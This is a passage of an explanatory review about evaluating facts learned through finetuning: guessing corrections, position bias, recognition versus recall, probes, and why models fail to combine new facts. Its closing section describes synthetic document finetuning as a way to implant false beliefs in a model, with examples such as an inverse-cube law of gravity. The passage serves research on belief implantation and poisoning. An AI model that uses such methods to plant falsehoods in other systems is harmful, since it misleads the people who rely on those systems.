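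School examiners often get the same effect by deducting marks for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 language models, with a penalty of 1/(k − 1) for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. If a model answers everything, its average mark is p − (1 − p)/(k − 1), which equals the corrected score. The GPT-5 models rarely declined, and the penalty changed the ranking of the models very little. The ranking changed more when the models had to list the options they thought were wrong and got partial credit for each wrong option they correctly identified.

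The correction is accurate only if guesses are random. An untrained model that prefers "heated" in the tarvium question, for example, would get a negative corrected score. More often, guesses are better than random, which makes the corrected score too high.

### When the model likes option A

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100 facts about invented metals, then tests it with one four-option question per fact. The model has learned 40 of the facts and always picks A on the other 60 questions.

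If the right answer is always at A, the model scores 100 percent. If the right answer is always at C, it scores 40 percent, which becomes 20 percent after correcting for guessing, half of the 40 percent it learned. Testing every question with the right answer in each of the four positions gives an average of (100 + 40 + 40 + 40)/4 = 55 percent. This corrects to 40 percent, so averaging removes the effect of the position bias.

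Now suppose that two of the three distractors in each question are absurd. On the 60 facts it hasn't learned, the model picks whichever of the other two options comes first. Over all the orders, it gets half of these questions right, which brings its total score to 70 percent, or 60 percent after correcting for guessing. Averaging has again removed the advantage of coming first, but the model still gets credit for 20 facts it never learned.

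Averaging can also miss facts that the model has learned weakly. If its bias toward A is stronger than its leaning toward the right answer, it will pick A in every order, score 25 percent and get no credit after the correction. Adding up each answer's log-probability over all the orders can fix this. If being at A raises every answer's score by the same amount, every total includes the same bonus, so the right answer still gets the highest total.

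Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured the bias by testing models on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 exam questions, with every right answer in the same position, once for each of the four positions. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst position.

| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer after five worked examples | Reasoning written out first |
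|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Large models are much less biased than the smallest one, and written reasoning helps most of them. But GPT-5.2 still had a spread of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even with written reasoning. Finetuning experiments often use small models and forbid written reasoning, and the bias tends to be worst under those conditions.

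*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid answer D. They could be avoiding the letter or the last place on the list. In the same study, a single run with the right answers spread about evenly over the four positions gave nearly the same score as the average of four runs, so one balanced run may be enough for an overall score. But the evaluator still has to test a particular fact with the answer options in several orders to find out whether a model recognises it without being able to produce it.

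### Answers that are guessable without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On questions held out from training, it scored 39 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25 percent, 83 percent on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. After the correction for guessing, the model would still get credit for about a third of the MMLU-Pro questions.

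MMLU-Pro adds distractors to MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of them, which may have made them easier to spot. The same could happen when an evaluator has a language model invent distractors for a newly implanted fact. These figures show how much a model could gain from the options, though not how much models gain in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

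For facts about tarvium, the evaluator can give the model the same test before finetuning. Any success above chance must then come from the options. This check won't catch a problem that finetuning creates. If the right answer is an invented name from the training documents and the distractors are names the model has never seen, the finetuned model can choose the only familiar name. The evaluator can avoid this by taking distractors from other facts in the same training data.

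Chandak and colleagues also checked how well multiple-choice results match open answers on mathematics problems. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Lettered multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85 percent of its errors the model chose the right option but got the problem wrong in its open answer. Cloze scoring reached 0.07. A small language model that compared the open answers with the correct ones reached 0.97. Mathematics problems require calculation as well as memory, so the mismatch may be smaller for plain facts.

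### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on when a finetuned model can recognise a fact but not produce it. The paper calls this difference the generation–verification gap. To test verification, the model was asked to judge a single proposed answer true or false, so there was no list of options and no position bias.

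The researchers used 150 invented facts, 25 each in politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, giving 1,500 training sentences, none of which were questions. They finetuned all the weights of eight models, a small and a larger one from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion weights), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion).

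After each pass through the data, the models had to name the cure and judge proposed cures, reasoning in writing before they answered. The researchers asked both whether a proposal was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model couldn't do well by always replying "True". The verification score averages accuracy on right proposals and accuracy on wrong ones, and chance is 50 percent.

In the first phase, acquisition, all eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero, so correcting for guessing would not remove the gap. With more training the gap usually closed, faster in the larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which developers normally monitor, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

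In the second phase, continual learning, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. They started this 0, 3, 6 or 12 passes after the models had acquired the invented facts. Generation scores collapsed, while verification scores declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

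In the third phase, updating, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. When the models had to produce an answer, they gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when they had to judge proposed answers, they accepted both, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. In the Hoibalbali example, this isn't a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures and none of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both would be a contradiction if only one answer could be true, as with the winner of an election.

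A multiple-choice test could easily miss that a model accepts both an old answer and a new one. If the options included the new answer but not the old one, the model would seem to have been updated. If they included the old answer but not the new one, it would seem to have learned nothing new. If they included both, the model would have to pick one, and the evaluator wouldn't learn that it also accepts the other.

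It's unclear how much the models had learned when they could only verify a proposed answer. The paper's appendix describes wrong proposals that pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could reject these using what it already knew about malaria, and accept the right proposal because it had seen both strange names before. A harder test would take a different invented drug from the same training data and propose it as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari.

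### How large is the gap in frontier models?

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on facts from their original training, including closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They report a large gap for every model, but the comparison doesn't correct for guessing. The last column of this table applies the correction, with k = 2 because there are two possible judgements.

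| Model | Open answers right | Judgements right | Judgements, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The gap nearly disappears or becomes slightly negative. The smallest model, GPT 5.4 nano, gave no correct open answers and did worse than chance on the judgements.

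These averages combine facts the models know well with lottery numbers they hardly know, and there can still be a gap for facts in between. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted 80 percent of right scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones, which averages 84 percent, or 68 percent after correcting for guessing. That leaves a gap of 18 points. Some of it may come from partial knowledge, since a model that remembers a score to within a few points can reject many wrong scores without being able to give the right one.

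The commercial models also showed a weaker form of the multi-verse state. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Judging a proposal still requires the model to produce an output. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe on the model's activations to look for what they call hidden knowledge, which doesn't reach the output at all. Their questions were about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe found 57 percent more knowledge than the best output-based score did, but in Llama 3 8B it found only 14 percent more.

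One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers asked whether proposed answers were correct, Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98 percent probability of being true. Only the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

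Such cases are not very rare. The probe ranked first an answer that the model never gave on 9 percent of questions, as mentioned earlier, and this falls only to 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which include a probability below 1 percent for the reference answer. The probe probably didn't just learn to favour answers the model is unlikely to give. The researchers trained it on correct answers that the model gave as its first choice and wrong ones from random sampling, which should, if anything, have taught it the opposite.

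A probe is an extra classifier, and the model may not use the information that the probe reads. The researchers also asked each question in only one wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that models can express some hidden knowledge in the right context. In that study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the preceding text from the original Wikipedia article. Without that text or written reasoning, they failed to reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

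Both studies are about facts from the models' original training, which may have appeared in many documents and contexts. A fact from a few finetuning sentences might be stored differently, but neither study tested this.

### A pass without an open answer

Suppose that, on a multiple-choice question about when tarvium melts, the finetuned model chooses "cooled" in every order of the options, while the original model chooses "heated". Asked an open question, the finetuned model answers that tarvium melts when heated. The evaluator can conclude that finetuning left some trace of the fact that tarvium melts when cooled, strong enough to put "cooled" ahead of the three other options offered. The trace could be a link between tarvium and melting on cooling, or only an association between the words "tarvium" and "cooled" because they often appeared together.

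A correct multiple-choice answer is not enough to conclude that the model can use the fact. When the model writes the control program for the casting machine, it has to retrieve the fact without seeing "cooled" listed beside three wrong answers. Its failure on the open question is some evidence that it can't. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the model might retrieve the fact if the question were worded differently, or when given the casting task itself. But the multiple-choice result gives the evaluator little reason to expect a program that chills the crucible.

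## Why can a model state a fact and fail to use it?

A finetuned model is most likely to state a fact but fail to use it if it saw the fact in only one wording, or if the task combines two newly learned facts and the model has to answer immediately. Training on varied wordings makes a fact much more usable, but combining two new facts remains difficult, and researchers disagree about why.

### Early failures

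Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot from the experiments on abduction, comes from an earlier paper, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model can act on a description. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, then gave it a question and a chatbot's name and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 got at most 6 percent right, compared with 2 percent before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases instead, it got 17 percent right. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in reply to new prompts, but they improved less at acting on them. When the prompt gave only an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", models had to combine two documents, and the best one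 got 9 percent right.

A description that a model seldom acts on can still influence its later training. The same researchers trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 1 for a positive film review and a bonus of 10 for writing in German. After 500 steps, a model whose earlier training data described Pangolin wrote 88 percent of its replies in German, while a model whose data left Pangolin out never received the bonus.

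Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model's ability to use a fact also depends on the order in which the training sentence states it. They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. For facts trained with the name first, a model given the description assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so a multiple-choice test scored by probability would not have detected the fact either. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt.

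Later work showed that this failure depends on how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversed test where Llama scored zero. It also reports that a new finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions.

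Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then finetuned the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about it. Rewording the biographies or shuffling their sentences helped considerably. Probes suggested that this was because varied text led a model to encode a person's details in its activations at the person's name. Otherwise, the model spread them over the other words of the biography, which a question doesn't contain.

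The result applies to models with no other training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, a model trained on one biography per person correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the rest. Their companion paper covers the manipulation of stored facts. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) cites that companion paper as evidence that models can recite facts they fail to compose.

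Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether changing a single fact inside a model also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes Lionel Messi's club from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his country of residence should change too. They used 5,000 edits and six kinds of question. Some questions required the model to infer logical consequences of the edit, combine it with other facts, or recognize the same person by another name. The rest checked that the edit had left other facts alone. Three popular editing methods could change the fact itself but did poorly on most of these tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. The finding doesn't apply to every way of changing a model, since models finetuned on many synthetic documents can use even false facts in new tasks.

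In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans ran the most direct test of whether models can combine two new facts. They finetuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also contained this combined question, so the models had plenty of practice with its form. On the remaining couples, the models recalled the separate facts and combined them well when they could reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

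The paper's revised version also reports successes without written reasoning. Llama could answer some of the combined questions if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if only one of them was new. For instance, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. It got about 20 percent of such questions right. The hidden-city experiment also involved only one new fact. GPT-3.5 learned from finetuning that City 50337 was Paris, but it already knew what people eat there.

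### Measuring the gap

Dai and colleagues tracked recall and use separately throughout finetuning. Let A_mem(t) be the model's accuracy at recalling the trained facts after t epochs, or passes through the data, and A_gen(t) its accuracy on new questions that need those facts. If training ends at epoch T, the accuracy gap is

ΔA = A_mem(T) − A_gen(T)

The time lag is ΔT = T_gen − T_mem. T_mem is the first epoch at which the model recalls the facts, and T_gen is the first epoch from which it answers the new question correctly ten times in a row.

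The new questions came in two kinds, which the researchers call chaining and intersection.

| Task | Trained questions | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo? (IGFBP3) Which drug targets IGFBP3? (Mecasermin) | Which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryo? (Mecasermin) |
| Intersection | Which gene or protein is a carrier for Acitretin? (ALB) Which is a carrier for Propiolactone? (ALB) What is a side effect of Acitretin? (Tinnitus) | What is a carrier for both Acitretin and Propiolactone? (ALB) |

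To answer the chaining question, the model has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 before it can look up the drug. It can answer the intersection question by repeating what it memorised about either drug, as long as it doesn't answer "Tinnitus", so a good score on intersection is weak evidence that a model can combine facts. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which recalled 99.6 percent of its biomedical facts, the accuracy gap was 22 points on intersection and 87 on chaining. On facts from academic publishing, it scored only 6.8 percent on chaining.

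These models learned 1,000 facts at once. In separate runs, the researchers trained a model on only the few facts needed for one question, and the gap was smaller. Qwen-2.5-3B answered 32 percent of chaining questions in single-question runs with LoRA and 61 percent with full finetuning, compared with 11.4 percent after LoRA training on 1,000 facts. But the single-question runs also used a lower learning rate and more generous grading, which accepted any reply that contained the right answer or formed part of it, while the 1,000-fact runs required an exact match. When the researchers varied the number of facts from 100 to 10,000 under the stricter grading, chaining accuracy stayed between 8 and 18 percent.

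The time lag was measured in the single-question runs. With LoRA, Qwen-2.5-3B needed 10.9 epochs on average to recall the facts for a chaining question and 16.9 to answer the question reliably. The second average excludes runs in which the model never answered reliably. Only about a third of the questions had a correct answer at the end of training, so the six-epoch lag applies to a minority of facts, and training for longer probably wouldn't enable the model to use most of the others.

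### Copying an activation between layers

Dai and colleagues suspected that their models had the information they needed but couldn't use it where it was. To test this, they developed a procedure called self-patching:

1. Ask the finetuned model a chaining question and record its activation at the word "embryo" after one layer, say layer 20.
2. Ask the same question again, but at another layer, say layer 12, replace the activation at "embryo" with the recorded one.
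3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The copied activation comes from the same model reading the same question, so copying it adds no outside information. The table compares this procedure with two other interventions on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Condition | Chaining | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 12.4% | 77.4% |
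| Written reasoning | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Activation from an unrelated question | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| Self-patching, best pair of layers | 50.4% | 95.6% |

In the single-question runs, the researchers repeated the scan during training. Before the model had memorised the facts, copying rarely helped. They examined 43 Qwen-2.5-7B runs in which the model eventually learned to answer the chaining question. At the epoch when it first recalled the facts, the model could answer the question in only 5 percent of these runs, but copying between some pair of layers produced a fully correct result in 63 percent. With further training, the model learned to answer without copying. In the failed runs, copying also began to work, but the model never learned to answer without it.

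Copying an activation from an early or late layer into a middle one helped most. Dai and colleagues therefore propose that finetuning stores a new fact in early or late layers, which is enough for recall, but not in the middle layers, which carry out multi-step reasoning. Once the model recites the fact correctly, the training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to store the fact in the middle layers.

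The 50.4 percent is an upper bound, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and choosing that pair requires already knowing the answer. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question got 1,296 attempts, and some will succeed by luck. The control with unrelated activations doesn't fully correct for this, because it copied each activation only into the layer it came from, which allows one attempt per layer.

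A more convincing comparison comes from about 500 runs in which Qwen-2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to combine them. Copying at the entity's name gave a mean score of 0.64, against 0.14 at a random position in the question, a difference too large to be due to luck alone.

### Training the middle layers

Since a model in ordinary use has nobody to choose the right layers for it, Dai and colleagues tried to build the copying into finetuning. Their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss, L_CE:

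L = L_CE + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_mid and h_late are the activations at the entity's name, halfway and three quarters of the way through the model. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is averaged over the tokens of the name. The method treats h_late as fixed in the penalty, so training pulls h_mid towards h_late.

With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6 to 18.7 percent for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 8.5 to 16.6 percent for the 1.5B version. Two Llama models improved by about two percentage points each. All four still recalled at least 97 percent of the facts. The researchers didn't use the method on the 7B model, so there is no result to compare with the 50.4 percent above. For the 3B model, choosing the best pair of layers had brought accuracy to 54.2 percent, and the new method closed only about a fifth of the gap between plain finetuning and that figure.

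The gains support the idea that where a fact is located in the model matters, but the choice of layers makes the cause less clear. In a pilot on Qwen-2.5-3B, pulling layer 18 towards the earlier layer 11 raised chaining accuracy from 10.2 to 15.9 percent, slightly more than pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 did. This fits the finding that copies from early layers can also help, but it is harder to reconcile with the simple explanation that late layers hold the fact and middle layers need to receive it sooner.

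### One sentence repeated, or 24 different examples

O'Neill and colleagues changed the training text instead of the model's internals. They taught Qwen3 models one invented fact at a time. One was that Zorvathine, a metal much like tarvium, melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested each fact with five types of question.

| Type | Question about Zorvathine | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is its phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
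| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How can a solid piece of Zorvathine be melted? | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a vessel made of Zorvathine hold liquid nitrogen? | No, it would melt in the cold |
| Counterfactual | How does it respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It would melt |

Some models trained on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a scenario showing one consequence of the fact, and contrasts with ordinary knowledge.

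An LLM judge graded each reply twice. Strict grading required the conclusion the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted replies that stated the relevant fact without answering the question. For example, if a model is asked about the nitrogen vessel and replies only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. The accuracy gap here is lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy. Its size isn't comparable to that of the gap Dai and colleagues report, because they compare scores on different questions rather than two gradings of the same replies.

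After training on repeated statements, the gap was 26 to 28 points, both for LoRA on two model sizes and for full finetuning on the smaller one. After training on varied examples, it was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve accuracy on application, composition or counterfactual questions, though accuracy on recall and paraphrase questions stayed high. Unlike the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch, Qwen3 could answer a reworded question about a statement it had seen in only two formats, presumably because it had already learned to answer questions in its original training.

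The varied examples have an advantage because some test questions also use a scenario or a contrast with ordinary metals. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained models on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. Across 32 facts, the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 after training on repeated statements. The models became better at using the facts without seeing any examples of their use.

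### What remains after twenty facts

The researchers also taught a model twenty facts in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before training on the next fact, and then tested it on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1 percent when they trained on repeated statements throughout and 46 percent when they used varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

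In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, then ten others, and varied the training for each part. How the model had learned the first fact made little difference. The table gives strict accuracy on that fact at the end.

| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

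So if an evaluator tests a model on a fact after further finetuning, the result may reflect the later training more than how well the model learned the fact.

A model that fails all the questions about a fact may still retain part of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability, ℓ, that the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact. The retained share of the original gain is

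r = (ℓ_now − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

where "before" and "after" refer to the original model and to the model just after it learned the fact. For example, if the log-probability of the Zorvathine sentence rises from −40 to −10 and later falls to −19, the model has retained 21/30, or 70 percent, of the gain. There were 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact under strict grading. In these cases, the median retained share was 69 percent.

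Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. The model seems to have developed a tendency to reply with recent training sentences, which may have kept it from producing the older facts.

It is less certain that the older fact was still there. Learning the Zorvathine sentence makes its name and general phrasing more likely, as well as its claim. Comparing the sentence with a version that says "heated" instead of "cooled" could separate these effects. O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence indirect and don't claim that the forgotten facts are recoverable.

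They also didn't control for the size of the weight changes. Repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a set of general questions dropped from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after twenty facts.

### Weighing the explanations

The self-patching results are the best evidence that a model may store a fact where its reasoning can't reach it. An experiment by Balesni and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this idea. Because a model's layers run in a fixed order, it has to look up Russ's spouse before it looks up her birthplace. If finetuning placed facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the model should answer about half of the questions correctly. But the model did little better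 than chance even when the researchers forced the right order by training the marriages into the first 12 layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the next 12. This training also damaged the model's recall of the separate facts, so the test isn't conclusive.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model fails to link the facts because of how it learns each one. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when trained on who Russ's spouse is, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when trained on where Hay was born. Nothing in this training makes the internal form of the output suitable as an input. If the model writes the name down, the name becomes part of its input, which would explain why written reasoning helps.

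Self-patching doesn't show which account is right. An activation copied from layer 20 to layer 12 passes through the layers between them a second time, so the model gets extra computation as well as a fact in a new place. The extra computation could help a model that retrieves IGFBP3 too late to look up the drug, but it can't explain why copying from an early layer to a later one helps, since that skips some of the computation.

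The evidence for narrow wording is stronger, because researchers changed the training text and saw the gap shrink. Narrow wording probably also explains part of the gap that Dai and colleagues found, since they trained their models on one question per fact. But Balesni and colleagues used 30 phrasings of each question, and their models still couldn't combine two new facts without writing out their reasoning. Combining facts was easier in the composition questions about Zorvathine, because Qwen3 had already learned before finetuning that liquid nitrogen is very cold, so only one of the facts was new. Qwen3 could also write more than one word, so it could state the new fact before drawing a conclusion from it.

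Models do seem able to combine some new facts. The models that Shaki and colleagues trained on a < b and b < c mostly did better than chance at judging whether a < c, though not reliably on every question. Their analysis suggests that most of the reasoning happened during training. If training arranges a, b and c in order, a model can compare a with c directly, without looking up b, but no comparable ordering connects Russ to the city of Showing.

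The direction of training explains the reversal curse well and may explain some failures after editing. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, which reverses the fact. But direction can't explain the chaining failures, because both facts in those questions ran in the direction the model had learned. It is also a reason to be careful about interpreting success when both facts appear in the same document. If "Showing" comes after "Russ" there, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly, so a correct answer might not involve a second lookup.

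Sometimes the task is too hard. Smaller models did worse on the chatbot tasks even with the descriptions in their prompts, so their low scores don't come only from a failure to retrieve the fact. In the programming-language experiment, Llama knew only about 65 percent of the real facts it needed, so its 20 percent score on combined questions is less poor than it looks. Difficulty explains little of the Zorvathine results, because the original model passed 91 percent of the questions under lenient grading with the fact in its prompt.

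It is unclear how much the difficulty of the biomedical chaining questions affected the results. Even with written reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B answered only 39 percent of them. The graders rejected any reply that lacked the label "Answer:", and finetuning on very short answers may have made the model worse at following the instruction to include it. The model's score also fell from 77.4 to 39.8 percent on intersection questions, where it could have repeated a memorised answer, which suggests that it lost some marks through formatting or muddled reasoning. Giving the original model both facts in its prompt would show how many of the chaining questions it can answer without having to retrieve them.

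## Does a model that states and uses a false fact believe it?

A model can state a false fact, use it in its work and still reject it when challenged. Plausible falsehoods are the most stable, and some persist through warnings, debate and long reasoning. Falsehoods that contradict basic science are less stable. For example, one model solved physics problems with a false law of gravity, then called that law false when asked to criticise a text about it.

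### How to implant a falsehood

Most of this research implants falsehoods with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who reran the hidden-city task on Gemma.)

1. The researchers prepare a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For cakes baked at 450 °F, it might explain why professional bakers prefer such a hot oven.
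2. They draw a list of key facts from this description.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and then thinks of specific documents of each kind.
4. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
5. The researchers finetune the target model on the documents as if they were more of its original training text.

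The main experiments used 40,000 documents per fact and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The team first thought that revising the documents greatly increased belief, but later found that a bug had made the unrevised drafts unusually poor. Slocum and colleagues later used documents of about 500 tokens each, for a total of 20 million tokens per fact, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

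None of these documents is a conversation, so if the model states the false fact in a chat, it has carried the fact over from a different kind of text.

Wang and colleagues tested their models in four ways.

| Test | What the model sees | Answer that counts as belief |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, knowledge | A question about a detail of the false story, with four options | The option that fits the false story |
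| Multiple choice, true against false | A question with both the true and the false version among the options | The false version |
| Open question | A question about the topic | A reply that fits the false version, according to an LLM judge |
| Context comparison | Full descriptions of the true and the false world | A reasoned conclusion that the false one is more likely |

The knowledge test is the weakest, because a model can pass it just by being familiar with the false story. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a blog post that repeats some of these experiments, gave a model the false fact in its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before a conversation, and added a few worked examples. The model did well on the knowledge test and poorly on all the others.

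The context comparison is the hardest of the four. Wang and colleagues found that scores on it fell steadily as the implanted facts became less plausible, but their models still tended to choose the false version in the other tests.

### Following one fact from the recipe to the repair bill

Slocum and colleagues use **belief depth** to mean how far an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. They tested whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it sticks to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

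Take the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F. The simplest test is an open question about the right temperature for a cake.

The next test is a practical task that requires the model to choose a temperature, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. The researchers gave the model tools and realistic requirements, which made the request look very different from an article about baking.

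A third test is to ask the model about a consequence of the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery should have for hot equipment. An oven at 450 °F requires more protection than one at 350 °F, so the answer can depend on the implanted fact even though the fact does not appear in the question.

The last test is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from several guesses. To estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, the model has to consider how long ovens last, and ovens that run hotter may wear out sooner. A high estimate is weak evidence by itself because a model could arrive at it in many ways, so Slocum and colleagues had the judge consider the reasoning as well as the number.

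The scores leave out ambiguous replies, which can make them look high. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 45 fit the false version, 15 fit the true one and 40 are unclear. The reported rate would be 45/60, or 75 percent, although only 45 percent of all replies fit the false version. This matters most for the indirect questions, where unclear replies are probably more common.

### Three methods and 24 facts

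Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
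| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. AlphaEdit directly edits a model's weights to change what the model associates with a subject, for example by replacing 350 °F with 450 °F as the best temperature for baking cakes.

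For SDF, they mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and excluded the marker from the training loss. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the implanted topic in unrelated conversations.

Prompting and SDF both led the model to use the false facts in questions about consequences, in Fermi estimates and, except for the egregious facts, in practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The method works on single sentences, so the researchers had to break each universe context into separate claims. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing context made the edits less precise. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well AlphaEdit can change a simple fact, such as the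 capital of a country.

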